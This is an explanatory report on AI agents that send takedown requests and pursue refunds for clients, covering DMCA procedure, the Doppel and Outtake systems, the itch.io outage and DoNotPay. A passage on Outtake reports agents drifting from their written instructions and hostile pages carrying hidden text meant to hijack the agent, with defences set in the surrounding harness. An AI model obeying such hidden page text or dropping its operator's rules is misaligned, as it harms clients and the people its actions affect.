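# AI agents that send takedown requests and pursue disputes for clients: how they work, who reviews them and who is liable

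## What does it mean for an AI agent to act on outsiders for a client?

An AI agent is software built on a language model that chooses and carries out steps, such as filling in a form or sending an email, towards a goal someone has given it. Companies and individuals now use AI agents on problems that only somebody else can fix, such as a website that imitates a shop, a copied photograph, a wrong charge on a bill or a home address in a data broker's files. The agent looks for the problem, works out who can fix it and writes to them. Often it sends a takedown request, which asks the recipient to remove or block content, an account or a domain. The recipient may be a social media platform, web host, search engine or domain registrar (the company that registers a site's web address for its owner). When the recipient complies, an online shop or an article can disappear within hours, and the person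 who loses it may hear of the request only afterwards.

In computing, an "agent" is software that picks its own steps towards a goal. The law uses the word for a person who agrees to act for another person and under that person's control. A vendor does not create this legal relationship by calling its program an agent.

Security engineers call fixing a problem remediation, and much of it happens inside the client's own systems. For example, an agent that suspects a stolen password may lock an employee's account. If it locks the wrong account, the employee complains and the client unlocks it the same morning. Some internal mistakes are permanent, such as deleting a database that has no backup, but the client controls the systems and bears most of the damage. A takedown request affects systems that the recipient controls. If a host takes down a site by mistake, the client can withdraw the request,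 but only the host can restore the site, and the loss falls on someone the client may never have heard of.

In an invented case, a shoemaker sells boots under her own brand and pays for an agent that searches for fake shops. The agent finds a small website offering her boots at a third below her price. The web address contains her brand name, the site is four months old, and the photographs look like hers. The agent classifies the site as fake and reports it. But the site belongs to a reseller who bought genuine boots from a wholesaler, photographed them himself and may legally sell them.

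### The chain of parties

The shoemaker is the client. The firm that runs the agent and sets its rules is the operator, though a client who runs her own agent is both client and operator. The model developer provides the language model that the agent uses to read and write. The reseller's web host is the recipient. The reseller is the affected party, the person whose content, account, money or reputation changes because of the agent's message.

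OpenAI (2025) describes a real chain of this kind in an account of its customer Outtake, a security company. The clients are businesses, which set lists of trusted sites, brand guidelines and enforcement preferences. Outtake, the operator, builds and runs the agents. OpenAI, the developer, supplies the models, which classify a finding as phishing (a fake page that tricks people into handing over passwords or money), impersonation or copyright violation, and judge whether the system should act. The agent then gathers the evidence and drafts and files the notice. The platform that removes the content is independent of the client, Outtake and OpenAI.

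A person affected by a removal may not learn the reasons for it. Doppel, another security company, attaches a model-written justification to each automated takedown, according to OpenAI's *Doppel’s AI defense system stops attacks before they spread* (2025). The justification is for Doppel's customers, and OpenAI does not mention giving a copy to the site's owner.

The client has a contract with the operator, and the operator has one with the model developer, but the reseller is party to neither. He accepted his web host's terms, but such terms tend to favour the host. Urban, Karaganis and Schofield's *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (2016) reports that online services routinely limit their liability to their own users. It draws on surveys and interviews with nearly three dozen services and notice senders. The reseller may not even have a contract with a search engine, since a site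 can appear in search results without its owner having dealt with the search company.

### Notice, removal and counter-notice

US copyright law provides the best documented route for a takedown request. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, or DMCA, added section 512 to the U.S. Code's *Title 17—Copyrights*, and with it the procedure known as notice and takedown. It applies to companies that host users' material, to search engines that link to it and to services that keep temporary copies. Suppose the shoemaker's agent decides that the reseller's photographs are copies of hers. Its notice to the host must contain, in substance:

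- the signature, physical or electronic, of a person with authority to act for the copyright owner;
- the work that the sender believes someone has copied;
- the material to remove, with enough information to find it, usually a web address;
- the sender's contact details;
- a statement that the sender believes in good faith that neither the owner, the owner's agent nor the law authorises the use;
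- a statement that the information is accurate and, under penalty of perjury, that the sender has authority to act for the owner.

The sender of a takedown notice must state under penalty of perjury that they are authorised to act for the copyright owner. They need only a good-faith belief that the material infringes, and they don't have to enclose evidence of copying. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 512 of Title 17* explains that the owner doesn't need a lawyer or a copyright registration and can authorise a takedown company to send the notice. Software that already has the client's details and a web address can therefore complete the form easily. A notice that lacks the essentials does not count as evidence that the host knew of an infringement. However, if it identifies the work, the material and the sender, the host must make some effort to obtain the missing details before disregarding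 it.

A host that wants the law's protection must remove the material "expeditiously" after it receives a valid notice, but the statute doesn't set a deadline in hours. Google says its average processing time for search removals is about six hours, and Urban and colleagues found that some heavily targeted services answered most requests within minutes. The host must then take reasonable steps to tell its user promptly what it has done, so the reseller first gets a chance to respond after the host has removed his photographs.

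The reseller can respond with a counter-notice, a formal reply asking the host to restore the material. He must identify what was removed and where it appeared, and state under penalty of perjury that he believes in good faith that the removal was a mistake or a misidentification. He must also give his name, address and telephone number, accept the jurisdiction of a US federal court and agree to receive legal papers from the sender of the takedown request. The host forwards the counter-notice to the sender, who can keep the material down by suing. Otherwise the host restores it ten to fourteen business days after receiving the counter-notice. Even if the reseller replies within an hour, his photographs stay down for at least two weeks, and perhaps for nearly three.

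Few people contest a takedown by sending a counter-notice. Only one of the services and rightsholders that Urban and colleagues questioned reported more than a handful a year. Services said that users know little copyright law and find takedown notices threatening, and one pointed out that a counter-notice gives the user's home address to the accuser. Rightsholders complained that pirates beyond the reach of US courts send false counter-notices without fear. One rightsholder had sent nearly 9,000 notices to Google and received seven counter-notices in two years. Two resulted from the rightsholder's own administrative errors, and the other five came from Russian or Ukrainian file-sharing sites. Because counter-notices are so rare, their absence is poor evidence that a host's removals were right.

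The duty to restore covers material that a host stores for its users, so it does not apply to search listings. Google offers website owners a counter-notice form and says it may reinstate a link, but it often has no way to tell them about the removal. Search Engine Journal's *Google’s DMCA Removal System Is Being Exploited To Erase Real Pages* reports that in 2026 Google removed two investigative articles by Press Gazette, a trade publication about journalism, from its results after anonymous complaints. Each complaint cited a supposed original that had nothing to do with the article. Google restored the first article within about a day of hearing from Press Gazette, but the second was still missing when Press Gazette reported on it. As a news outlet, Press Gazette could publicize the removals, an option the boot reseller does not have.

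### Why removal is the cheap choice

According to a U.S. Copyright Office page, no online service is obliged to comply with a takedown notice. Services comply because section 512 gives those that follow its procedure a safe harbour, which protects them from money claims over their users' infringements. A copyright owner who wins in court can ask for $750 to $30,000 per work, and up to $150,000 per work for wilful infringement, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026). Twenty infringing photographs, each a separate registered work, could in principle cost between $15,000 and $3 million.

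By contrast, removing material carries little legal risk for a service. Under the U.S. Code, a provider that removes material in good faith is not liable for any claim over the removal, even if the material turns out not to infringe. A host keeps that protection for its users' material as long as it tells the user and honours a counter-notice. So if the boot reseller's host removes his photographs and follows these steps, it is protected even though he was in the right. If it believes him and leaves them up, it risks liability if its judgement is wrong. One provider told Urban and colleagues that every decision to reject a notice felt like "betting the company". Karaganis and Urban (2015), in *The Rise of the Robo Notice*, likewise concluded that the safest choice for a service receiving large numbers of notices was to remove everything they named.

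Many services do not work that way. Most services in the 2016 study received few notices and had people read them. In 2014 the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, rejected 76% of the 21 requests it received, and the discussion site Reddit rejected 62% of 176. The effect of a mistaken notice therefore depends a good deal on where the agent sends it.

In March 2026 the US Supreme Court narrowed the liability that the safe harbour protects providers from. In *Cox Communications v. Sony Music Entertainment* it held that an internet provider is not liable merely because it keeps serving customers who it knows will infringe. The provider must have encouraged the infringement or offered a service tailored to it. Justice Sotomayor, who agreed with the result but not the reasoning, wrote that internet providers would now have little reason to follow section 512. However, Perkins Coie's *Supreme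 Court Narrows Contributory Copyright Infringement Liability for Service Providers*, a law firm's note, predicts that most providers will keep to the procedure as an extra layer of protection, and a lawyer in Bloomberg Government's *Cox’s Supreme Court Win Damaging—Not Fatal—to Copyright Owners* doubts that platforms can now ignore notices.

For hosts and marketplaces, the lawyers are probably right. The Court did not change vicarious liability, a separate rule that applies to a company that profits directly from infringement it could have stopped. Cox avoided liability under that rule in the lower court because it charged its customers a flat monthly fee. A marketplace that takes a share of every sale would have more trouble making that defence. Refusing a notice has been less risky since March 2026, but removal still costs the host almost nothing.

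### Reports that have nothing to do with copyright

Section 512 covers only copyright. A person who appears in someone else's photograph usually cannot use it, and the U.S. Copyright Office directs such people to state privacy law or the website's own terms. Reports of phishing, impersonation and trademark abuse (the misuse of a brand name or logo) also go through other channels, such as a platform's complaint form or a host's or registrar's abuse-reporting address. In those channels, the recipient largely decides what a report must contain and whether to hear from the accused. Some platforms allow appeals, but often there is no counter-notice and no deadline for restoring what was taken down.

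Enforcement also reaches companies that section 512 was not designed to cover. Urban and colleagues found that rightsholders pressure advertising and payment firms, which probably face no liability for what their customers copy. They also found that some platforms let favoured rightsholders remove material directly. On YouTube, 99% of copyright actions go through Content ID, the site's matching system, according to Plagiarism Today's *What Happens When AI Files Bad DMCA Takedowns*.

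The argument for these looser routes is speed. OpenAI's account of Doppel notes that an impersonation site can go up, reach thousands of people and vanish in under an hour, so a procedure that waited for the site's owner to answer would be too slow to protect anyone. But with these routes available, how much protection the accused gets depends on how the agent labels the complaint. If the shoemaker's agent files a copyright notice about photographs, the reseller can send a counter-notice, and there is a deadline for restoring them. If the agent instead reports the same shop to the registrar as a fraud, the reseller may lose his whole web address and any email that runs on it, and section 512 gives him no way to get it back.

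### From bulk notices to language models

Software was sending takedown requests in bulk long before language models existed. At first people did the work by hand, and Google received only 1,354 requests to remove search results between 2001 and 2008. But by the early to mid-2000s, record companies, film studios and the enforcement firms they hired had begun using bots that crawled the web for matching titles and artists' names. A single notice could list thousands of addresses. Urban and colleagues report that Google received 441,370 notices in 2012, containing more than 54 million requests. TorrentFreak's *A DMCA “Bot War”* puts the number of requests for Google Search in 2025 above five billion, or close to 10,000 a minute. Link-Busters, a company that works for book publishers, sent more than 3.2 billion of them.

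Some early bots sent copyright notices on very little evidence. *Challenges and Directions for Monitoring P2P File Sharing Networks* (Piatek, Kohno and Krishnamurthy) describes experiments from 2007 and 2008 that drew hundreds of these notices for university machines that had shared no files, including three networked printers. The enforcement firms took internet addresses from a list of supposed file-sharers without checking whether the machines at those addresses were exchanging anything.

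Bots of this generation only looked for matching titles or content, mostly on sites already notorious for piracy, where a match is usually good evidence of infringement. A match is poor evidence against the boot reseller, because his site does carry the shoemaker's brand name, and whether he may use it depends on where the boots came from. Language models let software attempt cases like his. Plagiarism Today gives the example of Tracer, a company whose AI assistant helped to target AI-generated pictures of Nintendo characters, which copyright and trademark lawyers could debate at length. People at Tracer approved every action. Doppel's system labels a site malicious, benign or ambiguous, and by 2025 it was starting enforcement without a person's involvement when its confidence was high enough.

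Language models also let the agent write messages that don't follow a standard form. If the reseller's host asks what makes the shop a fraud, the agent can read the question, write an answer and attach screenshots, which a bot that only sends notices can't do. With speech software, it can make phone calls. If the host still refuses, the agent can write a different letter to the registrar and another to the company that processes the reseller's card payments.

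## How does an agent decide that something should come down, and file the request?

Most of the pages a takedown agent examines are harmless. The agent works from signals, the industry's word for anything that might point to abuse, such as a new web address containing the client's brand name or a social media account using its logo. Madduluri, Chen and Arimilli, who work at Doppel, say the company takes in hundreds of millions of web addresses every day. That is too many for any company's staff to read, so the software narrows them down in stages and saves the slower checks for those that remain.

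### From signal to label

According to OpenAI's October 2025 account of Doppel, simple rules and a small language model, o4-mini, discard irrelevant material and record the useful facts about each remaining case in a fixed format. For the boot reseller's shop, the record might show the site's age, its prices and the brand name in its address.

A larger model, GPT-5, then examines the case several times in parallel, with different instructions each time. One set might cover impersonation, another misuse of a brand, and another social engineering, which means tricking people into giving up money or passwords. A specially trained version of o4-mini combines the answers and labels the case malicious, benign or ambiguous. GPT-5 then checks the label and writes the justification for the customer. The takedown starts automatically if confidence is above a set threshold. A human analyst decides when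 confidence is low or the results conflict.

The reseller's shop looks like a brand's own site, but it takes payment normally and delivers real boots, so the checks may give conflicting results and an analyst may review it. If every check flags the shop, the system files the request without a person seeing the case. More checks of the same page might not help the reseller, because the wholesaler's invoice that makes his shop lawful isn't on the page.

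Outtake's system relies more on the client's own rules, including its whitelist of trusted sites. According to OpenAI's July 2025 account, the client's staff can also add instructions in plain language. The agents search websites, app stores, social media and advertisements, and one model reads screenshots and video transcripts as well as text. The system scores each finding for severity. Another model looks for connections between findings, such as a fake website, a lookalike app and a social media account that are part of one fraud. A whitelist protects only sellers the client knows about, so the shoemaker's whitelist would not protect the reseller, whom she has never heard of.

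When a case meets the client's criteria, the agent acts through function calling, in which a language model produces a structured instruction, such as the name of a form and the text for each field, and ordinary software carries it out. Outtake's agent gathers evidence and files notices this way, and the system logs each action. It is unclear how often a person sees a notice before the agent files it. OpenAI describes automatic filing, but it also mentions expert review of recommendations and analysts who focus on "final reviews". The client's security and legal staff can override a decision.

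A newer Outtake agent investigates further before anyone acts. *How Outtake built a cyber investigator on Claude*, published by Claude's developer, Anthropic, describes a "Recon Agent" that starts from one fake page and follows its links to other accounts and sites. It can write and run code, and it can type into a fraudulent login page to find out where stolen passwords go. A typical investigation takes 16 minutes, and the longest so far took two hours. The resulting report on the whole network behind the fake page is much better evidence than a resemblance between two websites. Such an investigation would probably clear the reseller, whose site steals nothing.

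Outtake's engineers also learned that agents follow written instructions less reliably during long sessions. "Prompts are suggestions," one of them told Anthropic, and he expected an agent to ignore every word of its prompt eventually. The company therefore moved the steps that must always happen into the harness, the conventional software that surrounds the model. A client's rule against reporting whitelisted sites belongs there too, because the harness can block the filing whatever the model concludes. The agent also visits hostile pages, which may contain hidden text meant to take control of it. Outtake isolates the agent from its sensitive systems and is adding a check on each page before the agent opens it.

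### How analysts' decisions become training data

Doppel trained its labelling model on its own analysts' work, using a method called reinforcement fine-tuning. An analyst classifies a domain as malicious, benign or unclear, and the decision becomes a training example. The model attempts the same case, and a program called a grader scores its answer on both the label and the clarity of the reasoning. Training then adjusts the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. When analysts later correct the system's decisions, their corrections go into the next round of training.

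Doppel had taught an earlier version of the agent in a similar way. Its *AI Agents in Cybersecurity* says that the company first gave the model the same instruction in phishing, malware and brand abuse that it gives new analysts. The model improved but still failed on less obvious cases. It improved more when Doppel added thousands of selected past decisions.

According to OpenAI, Doppel chose reinforcement fine-tuning because different analysts sometimes judged the same threat differently, and it wanted consistent answers. But consistent answers can still be wrong. If Doppel's analysts tended to mistake discount resellers for fakes, a model trained on their decisions would repeat the mistake on far more sites than the analysts could have reviewed. The training data would include a reseller's side only if the reseller complained and someone recorded that the complaint was right.

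Doppel's analysts see the cases in which the system has low confidence, so their corrections mostly concern those. When the system has high confidence but is wrong, it files the request, and no analyst sees the case unless Doppel also checks a sample of its automatic takedowns. Madduluri and colleagues say that a team of experts labels data and corrects mistakes, but they don't describe such a sample.

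Successful removals would be a bad way for an operator to judge whether the agent was right, since a host loses almost nothing by removing material. An agent trained on removals would learn which requests hosts accept, including false ones.

### Who submits the request

Alethea (2026), a company that tracks online disinformation, launched a takedown agent in April 2026. When Alethea's platform detects a violation, it attaches the context, a risk assessment and any evidence that several accounts are working together. The agent then drafts a request that cites the relevant social media platform's rules, and the client's staff review and submit it themselves.

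Alethea's agent handles deepfakes, threats of violence, impersonation accounts and coordinated influence campaigns. Deciding whether a group of accounts is a covert campaign or a crowd of angry customers is often harder than deciding whether a login page is fake, so a reviewer has more to judge. A client that approves a request also can't easily claim later that the software acted alone. But Alethea's main selling point is that the request is already written when the client first sees it, and a busy employee may simply approve it without catching mistakes.

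Doppel is moving the other way. In an advertisement for a webinar, Doppel promised a "roadmap toward a fully autonomous" security operation.

Nearly all the performance figures for these systems come from the companies that sell them. Doppel says its agent cut analysts' workload by 80% and tripled the number of threats it can handle. Outtake says takedowns that took 60 days now take hours, and Netcraft, another takedown company, reports a median takedown time of 33 minutes for phishing sites. OpenAI published the Doppel and Outtake figures, and it sells both companies the models they use. It is also one of Outtake's customers, according to Biometric Update's *Agentic AI security platform Outtake raises $40M to fight digital identity fraud*.

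The figures may well be accurate, but they measure speed and labour. The reseller would want to know how often the agent reports a lawful site. Doppel says its earlier agent made fewer such mistakes than its human analysts, but gives no numbers for either.

### Why a good detector can be wrong half the time

Even a low false positive rate can make an agent's flags unreliable when most pages are lawful. In a hypothetical example, an agent checks 100,000 pages, of which 1,000 are fraudulent. If it catches 95% of the fraudulent pages and wrongly flags 1% of the lawful ones, it flags 950 fraudulent pages and 990 lawful ones.

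The agent correctly flags 950 of the 1,000 fraudulent pages. It also wrongly flags 1% of the 99,000 lawful pages, which is 990, so only 950 of its 1,940 flags, or 49%, are right. If it wrongly flagged 0.1% of the lawful pages instead, 99 of its 1,049 flags would be false positives and about 91% would be right.

In general, if a share *r* of the pages is fraudulent, the detector catches a share *s* of those and wrongly flags a share *f* of the rest, then:

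share of flags that are right = *rs* / (*rs* + (1 − *r*)*f*)

When fraud is rare, the share of correct flags depends heavily on *f*. In the first example, raising the catch rate from 95% to 100% would lift that share only from 49% to just over 50%.

This is a reason to use several stages. Suppose a second check reviews all 1,940 flags, keeps every correct one and throws out nine in ten of the false positives. The false positives fall from 990 to 99, and 91% of the remaining flags are right. But this works only if the second check tends to make different mistakes from the first. Doppel uses GPT-5 for both the parallel checks and the final verification. If GPT-5 mistakes the reseller's photographs for stolen ones the first time, it may well do so again. A check that brings in new information, such as a list of the wholesaler's customers, would be more useful than another reading of the same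 page.

Filtering out obviously lawful pages first saves a lot of work, but it may not make the flags more accurate, because the detector would seldom have flagged those pages anyway. The reseller's shop would still reach the detector along with the fakes.

Volume matters too. A system that wrongly flagged 0.1% of 100 million lawful pages would produce 100,000 false positives in a day.

### Where the request goes

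The simplest way to file a request is through a platform's public form. Outtake's bots fill in such forms and generate the legal language, according to AIM Research's *Outtake Says We Live in a Schizophrenic Internet And OpenAI Needs Them*. But forms work better for people than for software, and some include a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep bots out.

Some recipients also accept reports through an API, which lets one program send requests directly to another. Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for many websites that it doesn't host, takes reports through a public form, its customer dashboard or an API, according to its *View and submit reports*. An agent using the API submits a report of a given type and receives an identifier for it. Anybody may report a site. Cloudflare's *Customer abuse report obligations* says that the company sends reports to the site's owner or, if the owner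 has no working abuse contact, to the hosting provider. A reseller who uses Cloudflare might therefore learn of an accusation early, and he may be able to ask for a review if Cloudflare restricts his site.

Trusted-reporter programmes give selected senders a faster route. Google's programme for search removals admits senders who need to file in bulk and have a record of accurate notices. They can upload a file of web addresses without solving a CAPTCHA, and Google aims to respond within 24 hours on average. Google says a similar programme for live broadcasts typically expects new members to have sent at least 20 complete and accurate requests. Namecheap, a large registrar and web host, sets terms in its *Phishing Reports API* that require approved security companies to verify each phishing site before reporting it and to attach a screenshot, and Namecheap then makes its own check.

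These programmes are meant for easy cases. Google tells members to use the ordinary form for material on which "reasonable people may differ", such as possible fair use (copying that US law permits without the owner's consent). Namecheap accepts only phishing and fraud reports through its API. Under these rules, a complaint about the reseller's photographs or his use of the brand name should go through a slower channel. But the sender chooses the channel, and a confident agent won't recognise the reseller's case as difficult.

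A large operator uses many of these routes. In *Stop copyright theft with a DMCA takedown service*, Red Points advertises coverage of more than 5,000 marketplaces, as well as social media, web hosts and search engines. The company says it files over 5.1 million requests a year through official partnerships, including Google's trusted programme, and that a staff member reviews every case.

The recipient of a request may also use software to decide. Cloudflare (2025) says automated systems resolved 37% of the phishing reports it received in the first half of 2024 and 78% in the second half. The median time to act on phishing pages it hosted fell from 3.4 days to under an hour. Cloudflare's software scans the reported page, compares it with lists of known threats and applies rules based on its investigators' past decisions. The company says these rules allow for mistaken and malicious reports,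 and its investigators examine inconclusive cases. When an agent files automatically and Cloudflare's system agrees with it, a page can come down without anyone having looked at it.

Google also blocks reported addresses that aren't in its index, to keep them from appearing in search results later. TorrentFreak reports that these made up about 35% of the addresses in the requests Google received in 2025. Enforcement bots sometimes predict a pirate site's next address and report it in advance. This works well against sites that keep changing addresses, but the sender can't have examined a page that doesn't exist yet.

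### Following up

An agent's work often continues after it files. The recipient may ask for more evidence or ignore the request, and the page may come back at another address. Red Points saves each page's code and a screenshot in case of a dispute, and it follows up with hosts. Netcraft's *The Ultimate Guide to Domain Takedown Services in 2026* recommends having phishing sites blocked while the removal is pending. Netcraft can arrange for browsers and security products to block a site it has confirmed as a threat, so visitors may lose access before the host decides. YouTube says that a copyright owner who files a removal request can also have it prevent new uploads of the same video.

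If a host or registrar doesn't respond, the sender can go to the registry, the organisation that runs a domain ending such as .com. *Domain Registration Takedown*, a guide from the US non-profit research organisation MITRE, describes this as an escalation path and warns that takedowns are "notoriously slow and sometimes unsuccessful". An agent can track hundreds of unanswered requests and escalate each one on schedule. However, a host may not have replied because it examined the complaint and found nothing wrong, so an agent that escalates every unanswered request will take its weakest cases to the most powerful recipients.

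### How far each remedy reaches

Each recipient can cut off a different part of the reseller's business.

| Recipient | What it can remove | What the reseller loses |
|---|---|---|
| Marketplace or social media platform | A listing, a post or an account | Sales through that platform |
| Search engine | Links to a page | Visitors who would have found him by searching |
| Web host | A page or the whole site | The content, until the host restores it or he moves to another host |
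| Registrar or registry | The domain name | Every page at that address, and any email that uses it |

Suspending a domain name stops browsers from finding the site by name but leaves its files on the host's computers. *DNS Abuse RY Choice of Action* (2021), a paper on registries' options, calls suspension the most common response to malicious registrations and usually the most effective. Suspension suits a domain that a criminal registered for a single fraud. It is far too broad when only one page of a large site is at fault, because a registrar can't remove a single page.

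Since April 2024, ICANN, the body that coordinates the internet's domain names, has required registrars by contract to act promptly when they have good evidence that someone is using a domain for phishing, malware or certain other technical abuses. ICANN's *Advisory* on the rule tells registrars to weigh the harm of the abuse against the collateral damage of stopping it. It gives two examples. In one, a five-day-old domain shows nothing but a fake bank login page, and the registrar suspends it within two business days. In the other, a phishing page appears on one part of a car dealership's three-year-old domain, which also carries the company's email and its franchisees' sites. The registrar leaves the domain running and tells the company to remove the page by a set date.

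Copyright and trademark complaints are not on ICANN's list of abuses. Reporting the reseller's shop as phishing can therefore trigger a duty to act, even though an accurate complaint about brand use would not.

In December 2024 a complaint about one page took all of itch.io, a site where independent developers publish games, offline for several hours. BrandShield, which uses AI to find misuse of its clients' brands, had reported a user's fan page for a video game based on the toy company Funko's figures. Video Games Chronicle's *Funko and BrandShield say it wasn’t their fault itch.io was taken offline* (2024) quotes itch.io's founder, Leaf Corcoran, as saying that his web host and his registrar received separate reports alleging "fraud and phishing". He removed the page and told both companies. The host closed the case, but the registrar never replied, and some days later the domain stopped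 working. Corcoran suspected that nobody had closed the registrar's ticket and that an automatic system had then disabled the domain.

People could still reach itch.io by typing its numerical internet address, but few visitors would know it. BrandShield said it had asked only for the removal of one page and that the service providers had decided to take down the site. This may be true, but Techdirt's *IP Slapstick* points out that it doesn't explain why the request alleged fraud and phishing, when neither seemed to apply. If BrandShield's chief executive described its process correctly, software wasn't solely responsible for the request. He told The Verge that the company's analysts and lawyers decide what to do after the AI reports a problem, according to Slashdot's *Protecting 'Funko' Brand, AI-Powered 'BrandShield' Knocks Offline After Questionable Registrar Communications*.

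An agent could have avoided part of this harm by checking the address once the page was gone and withdrawing the report to the registrar. Software that tracks every open request can do this easily if the operator tells it to look for reasons to stop as well as reasons to escalate.

### How sure should the agent be?

Any system that files automatically needs a threshold, and OpenAI doesn't give Doppel's. A simple calculation shows what it should depend on. Let *p* be the probability that the page is a violation, *B* the benefit of removing a real violation and *H* the harm of removing a lawful page. The expected benefit of filing is *pB*, and the expected harm is (1 − *p*)*H*. Filing does more good than harm when:

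*p* > *H* / (*H* + *B*)

Suppose removing a fake boot shop would save its victims $1,000, and removing the reseller's shop by mistake would cost him $1,000. The threshold for filing is then 50%. In the earlier example, where the detector wrongly flagged 1% of lawful pages, only 49% of the flags were right, so filing on every flag would do slightly more harm than good.

The sender's calculation is very different because the reseller bears most of the harm. If the sender bears only 5% of it, perhaps through an occasional complaint or a damaged reputation, a mistake costs the sender $50. If the sender also receives the whole $1,000 benefit of a correct removal, it gains by filing whenever *p* is above 50/1,050, or about 5%. When *p* is 10%, the sender's expected gain is $55 per request, but including the reseller's losses, the overall expected loss is $800.

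In practice, some of the benefit goes to shoppers who avoid being cheated. If the sender received only half of the benefit, its threshold would rise to about 9%, still far below 50%.

Filing by hand used to discourage weak claims. If preparing a request costs $200 in staff time, the sender in this example gains from filing only when the probability is above about 24%. An agent cuts that cost to almost nothing, so the threshold falls to 5% even though the sender is just as careful about the truth.

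The right threshold also depends on the remedy. The table below keeps the benefit at $1,000 and changes only the harm of a mistake.

| Remedy | Harm if the page is lawful | Threshold counting all the harm | Threshold for a sender who bears 5% of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing one search link | $200 | 17% | 1% |
| Removing the shop from its host | $1,000 | 50% | 5% |
| Suspending the domain | $9,000 | 90% | 31% |

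An operator that sets one threshold for every remedy will therefore be too cautious about removing search links or too careless about taking down domains. Even a serious remedy sometimes warrants a low threshold. If removing a page that collects bank passwords would save $9,000, and removing a legitimate page by mistake would cost $1,000, filing is worthwhile when the probability that the page is collecting passwords is above 10%. Delay reduces the benefit of removal.

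The formula works only if the model's confidence score is a real probability, meaning that about 95 of every 100 cases scored at 95% turn out to be violations. To check this, the operator has to investigate a sample of those cases, including ones in which the recipient removed the page and nobody complained.

Recipients can penalize senders for repeated mistakes. Google may expel members who repeatedly send inappropriate requests, and Namecheap may cut off a reporter that keeps targeting legitimate sites. Losing either route would seriously hurt a company whose business depends on fast removals. But both penalties depend on the recipient noticing a pattern. If the mistakes affect small shops that give up without complaining, the sender's record will still look accurate.

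## How do agents pursue refunds, debts and data deletion for a client?

An agent that pursues refunds or debts has to read the replies it gets and decide what to do next. The company that receives the claim is usually also the affected party, since it would have to pay, so it has good reason to check the claim, ask for proof and argue. A takedown agent can often succeed with a single form, because a web host loses almost nothing by removing a page.

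Suppose the shoemaker's internet provider charges her $180 for a router she has already returned. A dispute agent first collects the bill, the contract and the receipt for the return. It then chooses a ground, which is a legal or contractual reason the provider owes her the money. The ground often has a deadline. For example, if she paid by credit card, under US law she generally has 60 days from the statement to dispute a billing error in writing with the card company.

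The agent then contacts the provider by form, email or phone and reads the reply. If the provider shows that the receipt is for a different router, the agent should tell the client and drop the claim. If the provider ignores the receipt, the agent can escalate to a supervisor, a regulator or the small claims court. If the provider offers $100 to close the matter, someone has to decide whether to accept.

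### Agents that phone the company

Pine's *How AI Agents Handle Bill Negotiation, Disputes, and Cancellations in 2026* (2026) describes how one commercial service's agent looks up the provider's prices and promotions and what its competitors charge. The agent then phones the provider, works through the automated menu and negotiates.

Grok Bot, an agent from Elon Musk's SpaceX, began phoning businesses for its subscribers in autumn 2026. According to PYMNTS's *Grok Bot Calls Customer Service, but Humans Remain on the Hook* (2026), it waits on hold, negotiates bills and books appointments, and the subscriber can follow a live transcript. *Grok Bot Can Now Make Phone Calls for You* (Hembree, 2026) describes a call that the technology creator Peter Yang posted as a video. The bot spent about 25 minutes on the phone to Comcast, turned down three attempts to sell him extra services and used a rival's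 offer to get a lower rate. It asked Yang before accepting the final terms. He reported saving nearly $500 a year and getting faster internet.

Agents also recover smaller sums. Megan Roszak, a business founder, told CBS News for *How people are using AI agents to handle annoying tasks* that she used to give up on returning online purchases because it was too annoying. She handed the job to an agent called Fo and got $250 back. People probably leave a lot of money unclaimed for the same reason.

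People whose agents failed are less likely to post a video about it. In *Using AI to write complaint letters*, Couch-Friedman (2026) warns that complaints to airlines, hotels and cruise lines "go off the rails" when travellers use AI to help write them. She is an ombudsman columnist who takes on cases that travellers couldn't resolve themselves, so she mostly sees the failures.

Some companies won't talk to an agent at all. Pine's *When Companies Refuse to Talk to Your AI* (2026) reports that some representatives recognise an artificial voice and hang up after saying they don't speak to computers. Pine suggests that the agent write a script and the customer do the talking.

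Company representatives refuse partly because discussing an account with a stranger could help a thief, and an AI caller that knows the customer's name and address may still lack the customer's permission. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) points out that people need to know whom an agent represents partly so that they can assess that person before making a deal. Online shops can already check a buyer's identity and ability to pay, but call centres have weaker checks, many of which assume that the caller is the account holder.

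### Calls in an artificial voice

In the US, the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 restricts calls that use an artificial or prerecorded voice. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) counts all such calls as robocalls. In February 2024, the FCC ruled that AI-generated voices are artificial under the Act.

A call to a mobile phone generally needs the prior consent of the person called. This restriction can apply to a single call, although Congress was mainly worried about mass calling. Someone who receives an unlawful call can sue for $500, or up to $1,500 if the caller broke the law wilfully.

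The shoemaker's agent probably runs little risk when it phones her internet provider's customer service line, which exists to take calls from customers. Phoning a plumber's mobile about a refund is riskier, and phoning a person who owes her money and doesn't want to talk is riskier still.

Cursor's *Grok Bot Terms* make the customer responsible as the "caller of record". Customers may only call people who have agreed to hear from them and must obtain any consent the law requires. The terms ban marketing calls, mass calls and harassment. Customers also agree in advance to receive calls in an AI-generated voice from Grok Bot on behalf of other users.

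Grok Bot identifies itself on every call as a virtual assistant acting for the customer, and the customer can't turn this off. The EU's AI Act requires developers to build systems that talk to people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless that is obvious. The person who answers may hang up after this disclosure, but without it they can't decide whether to ask for proof of authority or insist on speaking to the customer.

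EconoTimes' *Grok Adds Approval-Based Calling for Verified U.S. Users* reports that by December 2026, subscribers had to approve each call before it started and could join it or end it. Calls could also come from the user's own verified number instead of a temporary one. That may reassure a company that has the number on file, but a friend or small business that recognises it will expect a person, which makes the announcement at the start of the call more important.

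### DoNotPay and the untested lawyer

If phoning doesn't work, the next step is often a legal threat. DoNotPay sold subscriptions to what it called the world's first robot lawyer, at one time for $36 every two months. It advertised that customers could sue anyone at the press of a button, and that it would write an "ironclad" demand letter tailored to each case. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) decided that the company couldn't support these claims.

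The FTC's *Complaint* describes what happened when an assault victim chose the "Sue Now" feature. The chatbot asked for a short phrase describing the incident. It then invited questions or concerns, but answered anything the subscriber typed with the same message about updating their profile. The service produced a half-page letter with the phrase, a demand for money and a warning that refusing to settle could lead to a costly judgment. It had largely skipped collecting the facts and choosing grounds for the claim before making the threat.

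According to the FTC, DoNotPay's staff hadn't tested the quality of the documents and advice produced by most of its legal features, and the company had never hired a lawyer to do so. It used OpenAI's ChatGPT and other technologies, none of which had been trained on a full and current body of US law. Another feature supposedly checked a small business's website for hundreds of legal violations, using only the owner's email address. The company's site also attributed praise to the *Los Angeles Times* that came from a high-school student's piece on a website for young contributors.

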